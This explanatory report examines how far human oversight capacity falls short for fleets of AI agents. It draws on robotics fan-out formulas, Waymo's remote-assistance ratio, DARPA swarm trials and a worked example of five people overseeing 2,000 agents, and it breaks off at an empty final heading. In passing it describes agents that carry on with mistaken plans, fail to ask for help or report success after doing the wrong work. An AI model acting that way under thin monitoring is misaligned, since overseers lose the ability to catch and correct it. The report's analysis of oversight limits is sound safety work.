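# Overseeing AI agents that vastly outnumber the people accountable for them

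## What oversight capacity is and why it runs short

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools to take actions, such as opening files, running commands, sending messages and changing records. One person can now start hundreds of agents in an afternoon, and some person or organisation is still accountable for what each of them does. Oversight means following the agents' activity closely enough to understand it and correct it when it goes wrong. Oversight capacity is how much activity the available people can examine, understand and correct in a given time. It runs short because an operator can multiply its agents within minutes, but its people have no more hours to review them.

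### Agents, subagents and fleets

The agents in this report run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model, which then plans the next step.

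Ordinary software also loops and acts, but Foster (2026) distinguishes it from agents in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writing that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". The code of an ordinary program fixes its behaviour in advance, so a person can review the code once and rely on that review afterwards. An agent decides what to do while it runs. Reviewing its instructions leaves a supervisor unable to predict most of what it will do, so someone has to check at least some of its actions.

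Each running copy counts as one agent, even if a thousand copies share the same model and instructions, because each has its own task and history. A subagent is an agent started by another agent rather than by a person. A fleet is all the agents that one operator (a person or an organisation) runs at a given time. The accountable person is the human who must answer for what an agent does, legally or within an organisation.

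Enlarging a fleet of agents takes little effort. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user describes a task and Claude writes a short script that starts dozens to hundreds of subagents in a run, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. One line of the script can start a subagent for every file in a list, so the user types the same sentence whether the list has five files or five hundred.

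So adding another agent takes almost no human effort, though it does cost money. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, describes a group of agents that put 800 hours into a research problem for about $18,000 of computing, or some $22 an hour. That is a significant expense for a fleet of thousands, but an operator with the budget can buy another thousand agent-hours today. Adding a thousand hours of attention from people who know the system takes longer, because the operator has to find and train those people first, and each of them still reads at the speed of a person. Each hour of their attention may also accomplish less as the agents multiply. The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Your parallel Agent limit*, describes running four agents as holding four separate mental models at once, each with its own codebase and its own sense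 of how far to trust the output.

### Three ways to oversee

A person can approve each action before it happens, step in when something calls for help, or audit the record afterwards.

When a person must approve actions beforehand, the agent waits for each decision, so the time required grows in proportion to the number of actions. Prior approval can prevent an irreversible mistake, such as a payment to a fraudster, if the reviewer recognises it. Users tend not to keep reviewing every action for long, and the products make it easy to stop. Claude Code, for example, can show the planned phases of a workflow and ask the user to approve them before it starts. According to Anthropic, in manual mode it asks at every run, unless the user has told it not to ask again for that workflow, and in auto mode it asks only at the first launch. It never asks if the user has chosen to bypass permissions or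 if another program has started Claude Code. The subagents' individual tool calls still go through permission rules, but for long runs the documentation suggests allowing the necessary tools in advance. One approval can therefore cover several hundred agents, in which case the user has approved a plan and a list of tools, but nobody has approved the individual actions.

Stepping in takes a person's time only when they are called, so anyone with a large fleet of agents ends up depending on it. VentureBeat's *The creator of Claude Code just revealed his workflow* reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, ran five copies of it in numbered terminal tabs and let system notifications tell him when one needed input. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may well not ask for help, so something else has to notice the mistake. By then some of the damage may have happened,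 and the person can prevent only the rest. People also have to step in often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own researchers use agents, found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight human hours needed at least one human intervention. Most of these were presumably course corrections and not averted disasters, but they still take up the person's time.

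The auditor decides how much time an audit takes, whatever the size of the fleet. An audit comes too late to stop the action under review, but it can lead to a reversal, if the action is reversible, and prevent the next case. The benefit of prevention may be larger with agents than with employees because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a flaw in a shared specification repeats identically across every agent that runs on it. Finding the flaw once can be enough to fix it in all of them.

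All three draw on the same stock of hours. An hour of approvals is an hour without audits.

### How many agents people run

The largest figures come from Cherny. On 8 June 2026, five months after the five terminal tabs, he told a conference that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning, and that on some days the number reached thousands or tens of thousands. Most of the prompting, he added, now comes from another Claude (reported by the journalist Sharon Goldman, 2026, in *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says there are days he …*). In July he posted a document called "Steps of AI Adoption", which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes and criticises. At the document's fourth step, "AI-native", hundreds to thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people "monitor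 by exception", looking only when something stands out. Cherny placed Anthropic at step three and "pushing toward 4".

Measured averages are far lower. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation got 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At eight hours to a workday, that is about 25 agent-hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Use varied widely. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Tecla's *Your next engineer might be 12 agents*, an industry newsletter, relays another OpenAI figure, that the most active users of its coding agent Codex generate over 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to two or three agents running around the clock. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found in a month of Claude Code data that 84% of users ran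 one or two agents at a time. Jellyfish counted sessions, so a session with a hundred subagents presumably counted as one.

Fleets of agents hardly exist yet outside software. Reid and colleagues consulted people in insurance, finance and online marketplaces, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations had several agents each but were rarely building systems of agents designed to work together, except for coding.

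The gap between five-figure fleets and averages of one or two exists partly because a few people run far more agents than the rest, and partly because different counts use "agent" to mean different things. A registered agent has an entry in a directory or an account on a service, but may have done nothing for months. The headline number for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, counted registered agents. A running agent is working now. A consequential agent can change something that matters outside its own workspace, for instance by moving money, deleting records or publishing code. An agent that reads one file and returns a list of suspicious lines is running, but there is little to oversee.

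Even "running" is ambiguous, since it can refer to all the agents started over a period or only those working at the same time. According to MCP Directory's *Running Claude Code agents in parallel*, a Claude Code workflow is limited to 16 agents at once and 1,000 in total per run. Someone who launches ten full runs in a day starts 10,000 agents but may never have more than 160 working at once. Cherny's remarks, as Goldman reports them, don't make clear which count he meant by tens of thousands. The most useful number for planning oversight would be consequential actions per day, which none of these sources publishes.

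### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues call the resulting failure "oversight saturation". It happens because agents decide and act faster than the people nominally in charge can check them. The researchers also describe how review deteriorates. Reviewers under such a load usually keep reviewing, but their reviews become less substantive. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output because it is usually right, leads them to give up their own understanding of the task, so they have nothing to compare the output with. After enough approval requests, decision fatigue sets in and they approve by reflex. They may then disengage. Over a longer time, they lose the skills they would need to judge the work at all.

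The paper warns that this state can last for a long while before any particular failure gets through. It can go unnoticed because a log of approvals looks the same whether the reviewer read each case or clicked through the pile. A saturated process can even look healthier than a sound one, since the queue is short and reviewers seldom object. Approving cases without reading them leads to the same results as careful review until a harmful action arrives. An operator who wants to detect the problem sooner has to measure the reviewing itself. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they overrule the agent.

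Saturation means that a reviewer has too much work to check in the time available. The same paper distinguishes it from illegibility, where the reviewer has enough time but cannot reconstruct what happened because the reasoning is scattered across many agents' records. A large fleet is likely to have both problems.

Some evidence suggests that volume is already reducing review. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, as in 2024. For the 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk (at least 300 in some quarter), the rate fell from around 50% in 2024 to below 30%. When the study held the set of active repositories constant, the rate fell only to about 40%.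 Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, on changes with and without signs of AI. These declines are consistent with reviewers being saturated, but they don't prove that anyone missed anything. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, and the study sorted the bulk accounts by volume, not by AI use.

Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for companies that adopt its agents, notes that security teams are sized for human output, so when agents multiply that output, either the review queue grows or code ships with too little review.

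A single project can exceed one person's capacity for oversight. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the developer Jarred Sumner used hundreds of agents to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into another programming language, producing about 750,000 lines in eleven days. A careful reader who managed 500 lines an hour would need 1,500 hours, most of a working year, to read the result once. Sumner could also rely on an existing set of tests, and the new version passed 99.8% of them. Much of the work that people give to agents has no such tests.

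### Five people and 2,000 agents

To illustrate the shortage, suppose five people are accountable for 2,000 agents that run day and night. Each agent takes 50 logged actions an hour. Each person reviews actions for six hours a day and spends two minutes on each one.

- Actions per day: 2,000 × 50 × 24 = 2,400,000
- Reviews per day: 5 people × 6 hours × 30 an hour = 900
- Coverage, the share of actions that anyone examines: 900 ÷ 2,400,000 = 0.0375%

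That is one action in about 2,700. The operator would need about 13,300 reviewers to examine every action at the same pace. Even if the reviewers worked twice as fast and the agents ran for only eight hours a day, coverage would rise sixfold but still be under a quarter of one percent.

The oversight ratio is the number of agents per person on duty to supervise them. With 2,000 agents and five supervisors, the ratio is 400 to 1 only while all five are working. If they all review during the same six hours, the agents run unattended for the other eighteen. If their thirty hours of daily review are spread evenly over the day, an average of 1.25 people are on duty, and the ratio is 1,600 to 1. Whether anyone can supervise that many agents is a separate question, which researchers on human–robot teams study under the name "fan-out".

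If the team must approve every action beforehand, its 900 decisions a day would let each agent act about once every two days, making the fleet pointless. If the team steps in when called, and each call takes ten minutes instead of two because the person has to learn the situation, it can answer 180 calls a day, or one from each agent every eleven days. If the team only audits, it reviews on average less than one of the 1,200 actions each agent takes in a day.

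If only one action in a hundred is consequential and the team can spend all its reviews on those, coverage of consequential actions rises to 900 in 24,000, or 3.75%. But something has to pick out the 24,000 from the 2.4 million first, and the five people cannot do that by reading. Coverage is also only the share of actions that somebody looks at, and a tired reviewer may miss some of the harmful ones among them.

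## Calculating how many agents one person can supervise

If five people are on duty for 2,000 agents, each has 400 to supervise. Roboticists have studied since the early 2000s how many machines one person can keep working, a number they call the fan-out. Their formula needs only two measurements, but it tends to overestimate the fan-out for robots and probably greatly overestimates it for software agents. It is therefore more useful for ruling out a staffing plan than for justifying one.

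### The basic formula

A robot that nobody attends to becomes less effective over time as it drifts off course or stops at an obstacle. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich defined neglect time (NT) as how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) as how long the person then needs to bring its performance back up.

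Each robot goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and occupies the person for IT of it. Its share of the person's attention is IT/(NT + IT). Fan-out (FO) is the number of such shares that fit into one person's time:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can supervise ten.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. An agent that takes half as many actions an hour will probably need help half as often and get half as much done. Increasing neglect time can also increase interaction time. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might run alone for a long while, but writing the orders could take more effort than it saves. Likewise, if a user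 spends an hour writing instructions for an agent's four-hour run, that hour counts as interaction time and limits the fan-out to 5.

The formula applies to identical machines that do not affect each other. It also requires a person who turns to each machine the moment it needs help, leaves it the moment it has recovered and loses no time switching between machines. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo call this a severe limitation, since people rarely behave that way.

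Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots that searched a maze. Eight people competed for prize money, each with 18 robots and ten hidden targets to find. On average, each person kept 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 when they bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 when they planned a route around whatever they could see. With the planning robots, the average was 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles, and 4.0 on a smaller display where people had to scroll to see the whole maze. Fan-out therefore depends on the machine, the task and the screen, so an operator cannot apply a figure measured with one fleet to another.

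Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by placing robots at random in a maze and timing them until they got stuck. The times were much too long, because actual users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or did not trust it and gave it short errands. Olsen and Wood switched to "activity time", which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. An operator who takes neglect time from a benchmark of how long an agent can work alone is likely to overestimate it in the same way.

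They also divided interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and picking one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. Checking takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ more. If an operator measures six minutes of interaction time with three agents, the time will probably be longer with thirty.

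### Waiting time

A machine in trouble often has to wait before anybody helps it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Some of the waiting comes from queues. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two machines need help at once, one of them waits. The rest comes from problems that nobody has noticed, perhaps because the person has too much to do, or so little that their attention wanders.

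Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting with 12 people, most with some piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on attack missions. Everyone did one session with seven unexpected changes of plan and another with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest showed a table of times. Another turned the table into a graphic timeline, and a third also flagged busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. The most automated version armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which Cummings and Mitchell call management by exception.

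Handling a problem took 82 seconds on average, and waiting in a queue took 35. The average delay for problems nobody had noticed was 264 seconds, and these problems accounted for 63% of all delay in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waiting times from the busier session into the formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop, 36%, was for management by exception, which was supposed to remove most of the waiting. People struggled with the version that suggested schedule changes because they kept trying to perfect the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention.

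With three people per version, the exact percentages don't mean much. The broader result, that unnoticed problems do several times as much harm as queues, is more credible and also more worrying for a fleet of agents. An operator can shorten a queue by adding staff, but that helps much less with a problem none of them can see.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its mathematical analysis and simulations, neglect and interaction times varied, as they do in practice, and one person could always manage a team at least as large as the basic formula predicts. The disagreement is probably about what it means to manage a machine. Mau wanted to get more done with the same human time, and an extra robot can increase the total work done even if it sometimes stands idle. Cummings and Mitchell were concerned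 with drones, which can fly into a threat area while they wait for the operator.

Either view can be right for an AI agent, depending on what the agent does in the meantime. An agent that stops to ask a question loses only its own time, but one that carries on with a mistaken plan may do more damage every minute. The lower figure is therefore usually safer for oversight.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent works for 240 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of a person's help. The basic formula gives 240/6 + 1 = 41 agents per person. If each agent also waits 6 minutes before the help begins, the number falls to 240/12 + 1 = 21.

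A person with 41 agents would be busy every minute of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once their utilisation, the share of time they are busy, exceeded 70%. Applying that limit to the basic formula gives 0.7 × 41 = 28.7, so one person could supervise 28 agents.

| Assumption | Agents per person | People on duty for 2,000 agents |
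|---|---|---|
| No waiting, person always busy | 41 | 49 |
| 6 minutes of waiting | 21 | 96 |
| No waiting, person busy at most 70% of the time | 28 | 72 |
| An hour before anyone notices the problem | 4 | 500 |

At 28 agents each, five people on duty can supervise 140 agents, or 7% of the fleet. To cover the whole fleet, each would have to supervise 400, and under the same 70% limit an agent would have to run for about 57 hours between interventions. If the five spread their shifts around the clock, an average of 1.25 would be on duty, and an agent would have to run for nine and a half days. Covering the fleet at 28 agents each would take 72 people on duty day and night, or a staff of 288 working six hours a day.

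Waiting time grows with the number of agents, but the formula treats it as a fixed input. In a standard queueing model, one person solves problems in the order they arise, taking six minutes on average. Both the time until an agent's next problem and the time needed to solve it follow exponential distributions, the usual textbook assumption. An agent then waits about 5 minutes on average if the person has 21 agents, 9 minutes with 28, and 28 minutes with 41. The table's six-minute wait is therefore about right for 21 agents, but a fan-out of 41 isn't achievable unless the agents' problems are spaced so that they don't overlap. These waits come from queueing alone and exclude any time before the person notices a problem.

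Whetten and colleagues found some support for leaving people spare capacity. They had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, alone or in pairs. When finding bombs was the only task, people in pairs controlled 2.2 robots each, compared with 3.5 for those working alone, but did not find significantly fewer bombs per person. The groups were small, so a real difference could have gone undetected. In a harder version with more robots, people in pairs reported 36% less mental activity than those working alone and answered 42% more side questions. The paper's computer simulations also suggested that people may do better below their maximum load.

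Sharing agents between supervisors did not improve performance in an experiment with robots, though in theory a shared queue should reduce waiting, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) describes a search-and-rescue task in which pairs of people controlled 24 robots, either as a shared pool or with 12 each. The people with their own robots did marginally better, searching a larger area but finding no more victims. Knowing their own robots' recent history may have helped them. In earlier experiments, 12 robots had already brought people to their limits or beyond.

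### What people believe the machine can do

In the older formulas, neglect time depends both on the machine's ability to work alone and on the person's opinion of that ability. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Fan-Out Revisited*. In their model, the robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and a team falls further below this bound the more the person misjudges that ability. They compared their model with the two most common older ones and found that both older models overestimated fan-out. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the new model's advantage in a different test setting.

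In the worked example, fan-out could fall if the supervisor's estimate of how long agents can run unattended is either too low or too high. If the agents can run for 240 minutes but a nervous supervisor spends 6 minutes checking each one every 60 minutes, that supervisor can handle 11 agents instead of 41. A supervisor who trusts them for eight hours appears to handle 81, but each agent then spends about half that time in trouble, and an operator who counts only running agents will mistake this for success. Better agents don't necessarily help unless supervisors also learn how much better they are.

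One way around the limit is to command machines in groups. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation that reports three experiments, Perkins (2025) found that large teams need group commands. The person then sees less of each machine and has less control over it. Developers who run hundreds of agents have accepted the same tradeoff. Cherny, for instance, leaves most of the prompting to another Claude, so a formula that assumes one person attends to machines in turn no longer describes what he does.

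### From robots to software agents

The formula works only if someone knows when a machine is in trouble. Olsen and Wood's robots stood still when they got stuck, but a software agent in trouble may keep producing plausible work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Those who missed hidden defects had often run tests and inspected the output, but had not produced the evidence that would have exposed the defects.

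People also miss agents that do ask for help. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but the developers missed these signals most consistently. They would return to a session and find it had been stuck on an unanswered question.

Agents in a fleet do not fail independently either, because they share a model, the machines they run on, and often the same instructions. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes over a thousand agent sessions that shared a set of graphics processors. Early on, agents had locked all the processors and about five more calls were waiting for each one, yet the processors were only about 13% busy. Timing a single agent would not have revealed this bottleneck. After a restart that changed several things at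 once, including how long each lock lasted, the fleet evaluated 3.6 times as many candidate solutions per hour with the same processors.

Suppose all 28 of one supervisor's agents fail at once. If each needs its own six-minute fix, the last agent waits 162 minutes and the average wait is 81. If one correction to their shared instructions fixes them all, the supervisor finishes in six minutes. The formula covers neither case, but an operator can make the second more likely by keeping instructions in one place where a person can change them for every agent.

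Errors also spread as an agent works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists contamination, where an agent stores a faulty result and reuses it, and cascades, where one error affects several later steps, among the ways long runs go wrong. The longer an agent runs unattended after a mistake, the more a person has to correct, so interaction time grows with the time it took to notice. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research finding that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers the workload, but that people understand the situation less well and recover worse when the automation fails. An upgrade that doubles neglect time may therefore also lengthen interaction time, in which case fan-out rises by less than the formula suggests.

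Tasks in a software fleet are seldom alike. A developer interviewed by Long and colleagues could not remember what they had told one session when they returned to it from another. Specialising may help. In the experiment by Whetten and colleagues, some pairs divided the work so that one person handled most of the mine-sweeping robots, and the larger that person's share, the more mines the pair found (a correlation of 0.89). An operator could apply this by giving each supervisor agents that all do the same kind of job.

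The formula also includes time for rescuing agents in trouble but none for checking agents that seem to be fine. At 50 actions an hour, an agent takes 200 actions between interventions, and the formula includes no time for anyone to review them. According to figures that Long and colleagues cite, coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an adult reads about five. In six minutes, an adult could therefore read less than one minute of an agent's continuous output.

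It is hard to say how long agents run without help today, because the available figures measure the length of a turn, the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's stop. A turn can end because the agent has finished a small task, and an agent can go wrong long before its turn ends. Latent Space, a newsletter, quotes Anthropic data in which the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds. Among the longest-running sessions, the figure rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, and it has probably risen since.

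*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems. In that study, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At 50 actions an hour, ten steps take 12 minutes. If the person spent six minutes helping each time, the fan-out would be 3.

### Experiments with AI agents

Long and colleagues also built and tested ParallelPilot, a planning tool and dashboard that shows which tasks depend on each other and flags agents that need input. Sixteen Microsoft employees, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on two small software projects for 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one without.

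Without the tool, they ran at most 2.3 agents at a time on average, and with it 3.3. With the tool, they also completed 5.7 of six tasks instead of 4.2, and 63% more tasks per minute. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well they noticed agents that had finished or needed them at 6.2 with the tool, up from 3.6. Their sense of control did not improve significantly (from 3.9 to 4.3), nor did their rating of how well their interventions redirected the agents (from 3.9 to 4.1).

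So a good dashboard seems to shorten the wait before someone notices that an agent has stopped or asked a question, which is part of WT in the corrected formula. It did not make people feel better able to correct the agents. We can also learn little from the experiment about the maximum number of agents a person could supervise. Each project had two tasks in the same file, two that depended on each other, and two independent ones, so no more than about four agents could sensibly work at once. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation, when there is too little work to occupy all the agents a person could supervise. The participants also didn't have to review the code, which takes much of the effort of oversight.

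The developers interviewed most often ran three sessions at a time. The most each had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who had delegated small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort, and one said that after a while "it'd be over your brain, fried quickly."

A much larger survey by the Boston Consulting Group found something similar. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) asked 1,488 full-time US workers about their use of AI. Self-rated productivity rose as workers went from one AI tool to two, peaked at three and dropped beyond four, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. Among AI users, 14% reported "brain fry", meaning mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their capacity, and this group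 reported 39% more major errors.

Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, gives reading and interpreting a model's text as an example of work that requires a lot of oversight, and contrasts it with having an agent complete administrative tasks. This suggests the number of agents matters less than how much of their output a person has to understand.

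The survey is weak evidence for a limit of three agents. It counted tools, and a single tool can run a hundred agents. People who use four tools may also have already had more demanding jobs. The answers are self-reported, and The Decoder notes that BCG sells advice on introducing AI. Still, nothing in the survey or the interviews suggests that people can comfortably follow dozens of agents individually. None of the robot experiments above found a person who could keep even ten machines active on average.

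### Measuring fan-out in a real fleet

An operator can estimate neglect time from logs of real use, as Olsen and Wood did with activity time, by measuring the time from one human instruction to the next or to the point where the agent stopped making progress. If an error is discovered later, neglect time ends when the error occurred, and the time from then until someone noticed it is waiting time. If the log records only when the error was discovered, the operator will count waiting time as neglect time, and the calculated fan-out will increase the longer errors go unnoticed.

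A more direct method is to give a supervisor more agents step by step until the amount of acceptable work stops rising. Olsen and Wood describe this "fan-out plateau" method as realistic but laborious, because each team size needs many trials. Their easier alternative was to give people more robots than they could use and count at regular intervals how many were active. Whetten and colleagues took this count every 30 seconds. With software agents, the count includes those doing the wrong thing, so it is meaningful only if someone also checks a sample of the work.

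The operator also needs to measure human time directly, because an agent's accuracy is a poor guide to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed humans to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%, about a third more.

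## The ratios operators use and the rules that apply

An operator that has not measured its own fan-out may look to other fields for a ratio to copy. Operators and regulators have set ratios ranging from 1 to 174 machines per person, and these vary largely because the people do different jobs. A supervisor who answers machines' questions can handle many more machines than one who watches them, and one who gives orders to whole groups can handle more still. The law gives little help in choosing a ratio, since most rules on AI require only effective oversight.

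### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles on 17 February 2026, according to its blog post *Advice, not control*. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, roughly a tenth of the 400 agents per person in the worked example.

The ratio of 43 cars per assistant counts every car in the fleet, including those parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, which allows a rough estimate of how many cars are on the road at once. If they average 15 miles an hour, which is a guess for city traffic, they drive for about 267,000 hours a week. That puts about 1,600 cars on the road at an average moment, or 23 per assistant. At 20 miles an hour, it would be about 1,200 cars, or 17 per assistant.

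A bigger problem with the ratio is that the 70 people do not watch the cars. When a car needs information, it sends a request, one of them answers, and the driving software decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher monitors each flight. Some of the 70 also belong to a team that handles collisions and contact with emergency services, so fewer may be free for routine questions.

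The website Human Progress treats the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The arithmetic partly supports this. Seventy people on duty around the clock for a week supply about 706,000 minutes of attention for over 400,000 rides, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average. But they could answer several short questions in that time, so the ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help.

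Waymo's assistants step in when called, which works if the software detects that it needs help and the car can wait safely for an answer. If the software misreads the road without detecting its mistake, it sends no request, and the assistants aren't assigned to watch for such errors. An operator who copied the 1 to 43 ratio for AI agents would be using a staffing level set for answering requests, not for monitoring.

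Waymo has grown since February. By September it served 13 metropolitan areas, but it does not disclose its exact fleet size (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That weekly rate is close to the whole company's in February. The latest public staffing figure still seems to be 70 assistants, so outsiders can't tell whether each assistant now serves more cars.

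### What other car companies disclose

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, summarises their answers. All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants intervene, so nobody outside the companies can work out how much human attention a car needs.

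The assistants' powers also differ. Tesla's can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo told Markey that its assistants do not drive, although some US staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a lane. They had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. A person driving one car can't attend to another, so a company that relies on remote driving probably needs more people for the same fleet.

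The response times the companies gave measure how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant. The averages ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the worst case was 500, at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. A supervisor of software agents would care more about how long a car waits for a person to pick up the request and work out an answer. That takes far longer, and the report has no data on it. Several companies said their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time, so waiting usually delays the trip without making it less safe. Few software agents have an equally safe way to stop halfway through a task.

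Every company also assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car asked for help, relied on incorrect information from a human assistant, and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

### One commander for more than a hundred robots

The highest ratios come from the US military. OFFSET, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), funded two teams to build swarms of small drones and ground robots that one person could command in mock urban combat. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one user of Northrop Grumman's system controlled 174 vehicles at the final exercise in November 2021. The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, brought 183 vehicles.

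One person can command so many by giving orders to groups. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describe how the Raytheon team's swarm surveyed a building. The commander chooses the building, and software picks the nearest free drones with the right cameras, four for the walls and one for the roof. Each drone plans its own route, descends to look, and flies home. Before the mission, the team combines many such orders into a plan, which the commander starts by pressing a virtual button.

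*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The researchers measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two commanders over 12 shifts, using sensors that recorded signals including heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Every five seconds, a model turned the readings into a workload score, with 60 or more counting as overload. Only 377 of the 12,181 usable scores, about 3%, reached that level.

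That answer needs some qualification, because both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for hours every week. On the main measurement days they had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. Other people changed the batteries, kept watch for safety and revived drones that the mock enemy had disabled, but the ratio includes only the commander. The workload measurements were also incomplete. An eye tracker did not fit under the virtual-reality headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different task. One commander rated vision as 35% of the total workload, more than any other part.

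The moments of overload are more informative than the average. On 16 November, with visitors watching, a commander launched dozens of vehicles at once. The day's highest workload score came seven minutes later, while the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their task or been disabled. The longest overload, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came while the commander was assessing how many vehicles were still active. In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said that launching a prepared plan hardly changed the workload. Directing a hundred machines therefore took much less effort than finding out what had happened to them, which is most of the work of oversight.

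Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload, but not the share of faults they caught. The system announced failed orders aloud and marked disabled vehicles on the display, so a commander could learn of many problems without looking for them. But a commander would probably not have noticed if a drone had searched the wrong building and reported success, and software agents often make this kind of error.

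People can lose track of a single machine in much smaller swarms. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. People were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight or more drones since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. Growth by two made little difference. Operators may therefore do better to enlarge a fleet in small steps, although watching dots for seven seconds is very different from supervising agents.

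Even if people could supervise agents at Northrop Grumman's ratio of 174 to 1, the operator would need 12 people on duty for 2,000 agents, not five. At Waymo's ratio, it would need 47.

### Rules that set a number

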